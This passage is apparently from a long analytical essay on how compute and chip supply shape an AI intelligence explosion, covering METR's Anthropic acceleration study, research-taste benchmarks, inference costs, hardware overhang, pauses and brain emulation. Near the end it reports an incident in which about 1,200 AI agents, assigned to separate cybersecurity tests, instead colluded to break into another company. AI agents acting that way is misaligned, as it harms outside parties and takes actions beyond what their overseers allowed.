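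Trammell adds that even with plenty of compute, two research teams that do the same work produce only one set of discoveries. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

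AI research has similar limits. A training run is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run. Researchers must also learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. They can't try every combination of weights at once either, because even if each weight were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings.

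Trammell therefore proposes that useful research effort is either the effort available or the amount that current tools can support in parallel, whichever is smaller. How the loop develops then depends on how fast the tools improve. If they keep up with the number of researchers, the ordinary theory holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. In the example with r at 2, the tools in this last case would support 41% more researchers with each doubling of efficiency, instead of 100% more, and every doubling would take six months.

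AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. Copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately, so Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump. But copies also share blind spots, so they are more likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Nobody has measured how these effects balance. Trammell suggests giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat work.

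The METR paper by Cunningham and colleagues fits these constraints into a wider account of how better algorithms speed up research. In this account, better algorithms help researchers find further algorithms directly, and they also make AI more capable, which then speeds up research. A shortage of compute for experiments could weaken this second route, as could a shortage of people for any research that still needs them. There could also be too little inference compute to run the AI systems that do research, or too little training compute to turn new algorithms into more capable AI.

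The work that only people can do could limit the pace of research for a while. If people still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes only ten times as fast. More copies of the same AI wouldn't help, because speeding up further would require an AI that can do the remaining tenth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models technological progress as both making AI labour cheaper and shrinking the set of tasks that only people can do. The paper deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion show only when AI can replace human thinking, not whether a lack of chips would then limit progress.

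### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's study of Anthropic. A small METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, reviewing benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, compute and staffing data, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability scores, which means that the company made about two years of progress in one. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

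Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are handled, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR itself said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. All of these findings concern well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train for and to test.

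Outsiders can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR, the company said these removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Staff reported much larger gains than the benchmarks show. The Indian Express reports that employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but that this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Thomas Kwa argued in a July note for METR that the increase still implies coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

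A compute bottleneck could explain part of the gap between the 12-fold productivity gain that staff estimate and the 1.9-fold acceleration. In the production function with σ at 0.5, making labour 12 times as productive raises output only 1.85-fold. But staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. If labour and compute were easier to substitute, a productivity gain of about three times would explain the acceleration. The two explanations fit today's figures about equally well but imply very different futures, because under the first, Anthropic is already close to the limit of how much AI can speed up research without more compute.

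METR looked for bottlenecks in experiment compute, training compute, algorithms and data, and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. That counts against the ceiling being so close. But METR was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

### Did extra compute cause the acceleration?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

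software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute stayed on its old trend, labour would have to become 3.2 times as productive to make progress 1.9 times as fast. If research compute had instead risen to twice its trend, labour would need to be only 1.8 times as productive for the same speedup, and AI would account for about half of the acceleration. Tadepalli's own calculation puts AI's share below half, while METR's tentative figure is 80%.

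Tadepalli is inferring what Anthropic probably did, without the private compute data that METR saw. The inference is plausible because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. But the loop in the theory runs on a fixed stock of chips, which no leading developer has had. The study at Anthropic shows that AI helps when compute is growing quickly, but not how much it would help if compute stopped growing.

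### Can AI choose experiments well?

If AI chose experiments better than people do, it could partly make up for scarce compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this on eight unpublished research tasks, including choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The AI under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single H100. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two to a task, and the AI is compared with the best human attempt on each task.

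The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score ÷ compute the AI needs to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Because each attempt uses one chip and runs one experiment at a time, a multiplier of 2.3 means finishing in less than half the time on the same hardware. The peak speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown by 62% a year, and at that rate faster hardware would take about 21 months to give the same benefit. Choosing experiments well also eases one of Trammell's constraints, since it reduces the number of experiments that must run one after another.

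The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability that better research taste alone could sustain an explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

That extrapolation is unreliable because it extends less than a year of data, and the tasks have quick feedback and clear scores, unlike much real research. Also, although AI has become much quicker at reaching a good result, the quality of its final results has not improved any faster. Measured against the experts' results and ignoring the compute used, that quality has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

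AI has done worse when it has to invent something. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported that models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The AI company Prime Intellect ran its own research tests, in which agents worked without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the best runs combined ingredients much like those in published work.

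These results make it less likely that today's models could run the whole loop themselves. They don't rule out a large speed-up, because much software progress comes from many small improvements. METR's sources at Anthropic said most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. But if an explosion needs occasional new ideas as important as the Transformer, people may still have to supply them.

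### How fast could AI improve chips?

AI can also improve hardware by designing better chips and helping to build more of them. These feedback loops are slower because each cycle includes physical work. The times below are rough estimates for a case where AI greatly shortens the design work but not the manufacturing or construction.

| What AI improves | What has to happen before the gain arrives | Time for one turn |
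|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments, then usually a new training run | Weeks to months |
| Chip design | Factories make the new chips and companies install them | One and a half to two years |
| Chip manufacture | Companies build factories and the machines inside them | Three years or more |

Designing a leading chip now takes years, and AI could shorten that a great deal. But once the design is finished, the chip still spends months in manufacturing, packaging and testing before large shipments can begin. Sales then take time to build up, as they did for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

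A new design also improves only chips that haven't been made yet. If the world's stock of computing power is tripling each year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If every chip made in that year had performed twice as well, the world would have 67% more computing power. If the stock were growing only 1.5-fold a year, the gain would be 33%. Better designs therefore raise the world's computing power faster when companies are buying chips quickly.

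Existing factories also limit how much better designs can help. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that chips can become only about 116 times as energy-efficient as the best chips of 2025, and much of that gain requires smaller transistors, which need new manufacturing equipment. To keep increasing the number of chips, companies would need more factories, more high-bandwidth memory and more electricity. AI could help plan this expansion and robots might eventually help carry it out, but pouring concrete, making machine tools and building power stations would still take time.

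The slower loops could still determine whether acceleration lasts. Suppose r is 1.2 and research depends on labour and compute in the proportions Greenblatt uses. On fixed chips, progress gradually slows, with each doubling of software efficiency taking about 22% longer than the last. If research compute doubles whenever software efficiency does, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. But if software efficiency doubled every six months, chip supply would have to quadruple each year to keep up. It has recently grown only about 2.5-fold a year, so chip production would limit the pace of progress.

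## Besides the date, what about advanced AI depends on hardware?

Chips still matter after advanced AI arrives. They limit how much work it can do, and their cost affects who can build it and who can pay to use it.

### The price of running a model

Once models have reached some level of ability, that level quickly gets cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked what it cost to run whole tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the price of a token by the number of tokens each model used, because a reasoning model can charge less per token and still cost more if it writes far more of them. Then they fitted a formula:

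log(price of the test) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time

The score is the fraction of questions a model gets right, and c is the rate at which the price changes for a given score. The analysis focused on models that no earlier model had outscored at a lower price. Among these, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

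To separate the causes of the fall in prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Any company with chips can offer these models, so competition should already keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year on the science test and 4.7-fold on mathematics. The researchers attributed the rest of the overall fall to growing competition among the other models. They then divided the open-weight figures by the yearly improvement in chips to isolate the part due to software.

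| Cause of the yearly fall in price | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| More competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Measured in orders of magnitude, chips account for about a fifth of the fall on the science test and a seventh on mathematics. The chip figure seems to contain an error. Rahman estimated that performance per dollar improves 30% a year, but Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a 30% fall in cost, which would be a 43% improvement in performance per dollar. Correcting the error raises the software figure to about 3.5-fold, and using Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% for chips lowers it to 3.1-fold, so the error makes little difference.

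The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not only those that were good value, the price on the science test fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the margin of error was wide enough that it may have risen. They suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed.

Meanwhile, the best available performance has become more expensive. The cost of running the top-scoring model on each test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, though this estimate is rough because few models set records. Costs can rise this way even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs ten times more. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on a set of reasoning puzzles.

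These prices affect when AI could pass Karnofsky's test for transformative AI, which requires it to cost roughly as much as employing people. Suppose that when a model can first do a certain job, it costs $3,000, and a person would do the job for $100. If the price falls fivefold a year, AI matches the person's price after 2.1 years. If chips stopped getting cheaper but the other causes of the price decline continued, matching it would take 2.7 years, about seven months longer.

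Some users are already willing to spend a lot on AI. According to OpenAI (2026), its median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August 2026. By October the median was $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. Much of this growth probably comes from running more agents at once, not from each task costing more, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably below list prices. Still, when OpenAI asked staff what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

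### How many copies could run at once?

Training is a one-off cost, as *GATE* points out, so the chips that trained a model can then run many copies of it:

copies = training compute ÷ (training time × FLOP per token × tokens per second for each copy)

Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, and lasts 100 days. The chips then do 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on average. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, generating each token takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP. The same chips could produce about 29 million tokens a second, enough to run 580,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each.

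The size of the model cancels out of this calculation, because training and inference both need computation in proportion to it. The number of copies depends only on how many tokens the model trained on, how long training took and how fast each copy runs. The run in the example would process about 83 trillion tokens. If developers train future models on more data in the same time, the chips used for training will be able to run more copies.

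One copy of a model may do more or less work than one person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* converts tokens into workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The 580,000 copies would produce 2.5 trillion tokens a day, as much as the thinking of ten million people. The second uses the number of tokens a task takes. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, so the copies would do the work of between 300,000 and three million people.

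Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025 could support seven million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced seven million employees.

Memory reduces how many copies of an AI can run at once, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading the model's weights and the record of each conversation. Long documents also take more arithmetic to process. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how fast all of Nvidia's latest chips, as of late 2025, could run one large open-weight model, correcting theoretical speeds with real measurements. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which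 is closer to how agents work on large projects, that fell to 500 million. A developer whose agents handle that much text might therefore run tens of thousands of copies instead of hundreds of thousands.

However, a developer has many more chips than it uses for one training run. At 25% utilisation, the run in the example needs about 230,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI matched top researchers and took as much compute to run as today's AI, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of them. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

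Developers can also run fewer copies of an AI at higher speed. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected a leading company at the end of 2027 to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. Dean based this estimate on memory bandwidth, which avoids the main weakness of the simple calculation. But the estimate assumes specialised chips and the rapid software progress of the AI 2027 scenario, and it will be much too high if that progress doesn't happen.

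### Hardware overhang

If there is far more hardware than a new kind of AI needs, people can run huge numbers of copies as soon as they have the software. This situation is called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) contrasts it with the case where the software comes first, so the first powerful AI is very expensive to run and stays rare for a while.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) responds to the claim that cheap brain-like processing power would soon lead to human-level AI. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises the response. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and growth will depend on getting more chips. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving long after it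 is good enough, so finding the missing idea will cause a sudden change.

Sandberg expected software to progress slowly because it depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, and extra researchers can't speed up either much. He concluded that AI could arrive early and gradually or late and suddenly, but that it was hard to argue for a late, gradual arrival.

The length of the delay determines the size of the overhang:

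overhang = (yearly growth in hardware)^(years of delay)

If the software came ten years after the hardware was good enough, and price-performance grew 49% a year, a dollar would buy 54 times as much computing as it did when the hardware first became good enough. If the total supply of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about 9,500-fold over those ten years.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the same idea to argue that AI could improve very quickly after reaching human level. In Bostrom's terms, the speed of improvement equals the effort people and machines put in, divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. An overhang keeps recalcitrance low for a time, because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying chips.

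Critics replied that developers would already have bought those chips. A member of an online reading group on the book points out in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* that if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, people will use plenty of it long before AI reaches human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* likewise argues that any promising AI would already be running near the limit of available hardware. Another member of the group suggested that the right algorithm might not work at all until it was complete, but accepted that someone would then have to explain why it appeared so suddenly.

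So far the critics have been right about how developers behave, since leading companies rent nearly all the chips they can get. Even if OpenAI had taken over all the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, it would have had only about nine times as much computing power, far less than in the ten-year example.

But training creates a smaller overhang that Sandberg's summary doesn't consider. Training the first human-level AI may take nearly all the chips its builders can afford, while running one copy takes only a tiny fraction of them. The same chips could therefore run hundreds of thousands of copies as soon as training ended. Those copies could work on far fewer problems at once if the new ability depended on heavy use of inference. For example, if each problem took 1,000 parallel attempts, 580,000 copies could work on only 580 problems at a time.

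A large overhang would require a new method that uses far less compute than today's. Cotra estimates that a human brain does roughly 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up. If an algorithm could learn as much from the same amount of computation, the chips in the example could train it in about five hours instead of 100 days. Nobody knows of such an algorithm. If researchers approached it through many small improvements, developers would use up most of the spare capacity along the way. Only a single large discovery would make all of that capacity available at once.

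### Would a pause lead to a bigger jump?

The overhang idea also gives people a reason to oppose pausing AI development. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), a blog essay, quotes the underlying argument that every year without the right algorithm adds to the hardware that will be available to run it once it is found. A ban on larger training runs could have a similar effect. If companies kept buying chips during a three-year pause, they could use them all when it ended, and abilities that would have arrived over three years might arrive within months.

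A jump in AI's abilities after a pause would bring AI to where it would have been without the pause, but no further. This is because a pause gives companies no reason to own more chips than they otherwise would. An ability that would have arrived in two years would still arrive at least a year late. However, people would have less time to adjust to each new ability after the pause.

The size of the jump would depend on what happens to chip purchases. The table assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power has just tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, that price-performance grows 49% a year, and that no chips wear out.

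| Spending on chips during a three-year pause | Computing power at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 70% a year | 18 times |
| Stays flat | 5.7 times |
| Halves immediately and stays there | 3.3 times |
| Stops | The same |

Supporters of a pause can reply that investment would fall, since investors buy chips partly because they expect better models. The table partly supports this reply, since flat spending would cut the growth in computing power by about two-thirds. But chips would still accumulate, and companies would have reason to keep buying them, because customers would still pay to use existing models. The number of tokens AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year.

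Better software could add to the jump. If researchers kept testing ideas on small models, and software improved two- to threefold a year, it would be 8 to 27 times as efficient after three years. A pause on only large training runs would therefore not stop a major part of the overhang from building up, though some software improvements would be harder to find without large runs.

Another reply is that the extra time for safety research is worth a steeper jump later. Sandberg thought sudden arrivals were dangerous because they leave little time to make AI safe and give whoever is ahead strong reasons to cut corners. During a pause, researchers could study existing models and build better ways to monitor them. They couldn't study problems that appear only in more capable models, and after the pause they would have less time between models to find those problems.

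The nearest real example is a partial pause at OpenAI. In July 2026, about 1,200 of the company's agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests instead worked together to break into the AI company Hugging Face, as Chan and colleagues describe. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI reports that its staff's documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, growing faster after the incident. Even so, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. A company can evidently move people to safety work quickly, but we can't infer from a partial pause at one company how chip buyers would respond to a long, industry-wide one.

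Overhang is a better argument against ending a pause all at once than against pausing. If governments limited the growth of training runs to, say, threefold a year after a pause, they could keep most of the time gained and spread out the jump. That limit would be hard to maintain, because every developer would own enough chips to break it.

### Who can build advanced AI, and how soon can others follow?

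If a developer's final training run costs $1 billion and uses a tenth of its research compute budget, the share at OpenAI in 2024, the whole budget is $10 billion. Very few companies or governments can spend that much. Falling chip prices haven't enabled many more to build frontier models, because the leading developers have increased their budgets faster than prices have fallen.

Cheaper chips do help others match what the leaders did earlier. If a follower has a fixed budget, the delay is roughly

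years behind = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in the cost of matching the model)

The table gives the result for a follower with 1% of the leader's budget. The last row uses Scher's median rate of software progress for developers who are catching up.

| What makes the model cheaper to match | Yearly fall in cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.5-fold | 11.5 years |
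| Chips, and software that improves 3-fold a year | 4.5-fold | 3.1 years |
| Chips, and software that improves 16-fold a year | 24-fold | 1.5 years |

If only hardware improved, a leader with far more money could stay ahead for a decade. Software progress shortens that lead to a few years or less.

Actual delays have been shorter still. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI. At the fastest rate in the table, a follower four months behind would have about a third of the leader's budget. Developers who stay this close are therefore probably well funded too, or unusually good at learning from the leaders. Similarly, the first groups to replicate GPT-3 had plenty of compute or large grants from others who did,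 as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports.

Small users get access to advanced AI later, but not by much. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that it takes a year or less for frontier performance to reach models that can run on a consumer graphics card. But the largest open-weight models need much more hardware. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, which is more than six H100s can hold.

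A follower that matches the leader's model but has 1% of the leader's chips can run about 1% as many copies at the same speed. That may not matter to a hospital that wants a good diagnosis, but it would matter a great deal in a race to develop weapons or better AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could use rapid AI progress to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

A shortage of chips would widen the gap between users who can afford the best models and those who can't. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year, well below the tenfold growth in tokens processed. If the shortage continues, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Those smaller models would keep improving, so most people would still be able to do everything they can do now, but they would lose access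 to the best models.

Governments also use export controls to influence who gets chips, but some chips get past them. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data that is consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

All of this assumes that advanced AI needs a great deal of hardware. If a new algorithm suddenly made it possible to train advanced AI with much less hardware, hundreds of companies and governments would already own enough chips. The discoverer's lead would then last only as long as the method stayed secret.

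### Could brain emulation come first?

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation describes another way to reach human-level intelligence. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a model of its cells and their connections, and run that model on a computer. They could do this without knowing how to design a mind, though they would need to know how brain cells behave.

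Cheap hardware helps brain emulation by making emulations cheaper to run. An emulation gets its abilities from the scanned brain, so it needs no huge training run, but running it may take a lot of computation. Carlsmith's estimate from the brain's parts was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and 100 H100s reach the top of that range at peak speed. If an emulation also had to track the chemistry inside each cell and needed 10²² FLOP/s, for example, it would take ten million H100s.

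In 2010, Sandberg thought emulation might avoid a late and sudden arrival of AI. Emulation might come while computing power was still scarce, in which case it would spread only as fast as hardware allowed. Better scanning and neuroscience could bring it sooner. But if neuroscience held emulation back, hardware would keep improving in the meantime, and emulation would have a hardware overhang of its own. Brain research might also help someone build other AI first, which Sandberg thought would be fairly good news if it happened early enough for hardware to limit that AI.

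Cheap computing has since helped AI much more than emulation. Developers could turn each increase in computing power into a better model by training on more data. More chips do little for emulation without a suitable brain scan to run, and nobody has scanned a whole human brain in the necessary detail or shown how to turn such a scan into a working mind. Emulation therefore seems very unlikely to come before other forms of advanced AI, although AI might speed up the neuroscience that emulation needs.

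If researchers solved those problems, the number of emulations they could run would depend on how much detail each one needed. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s. At peak speed, those chips could run about 200,000 emulations if each needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but only two if each needed 10²² FLOP/s.
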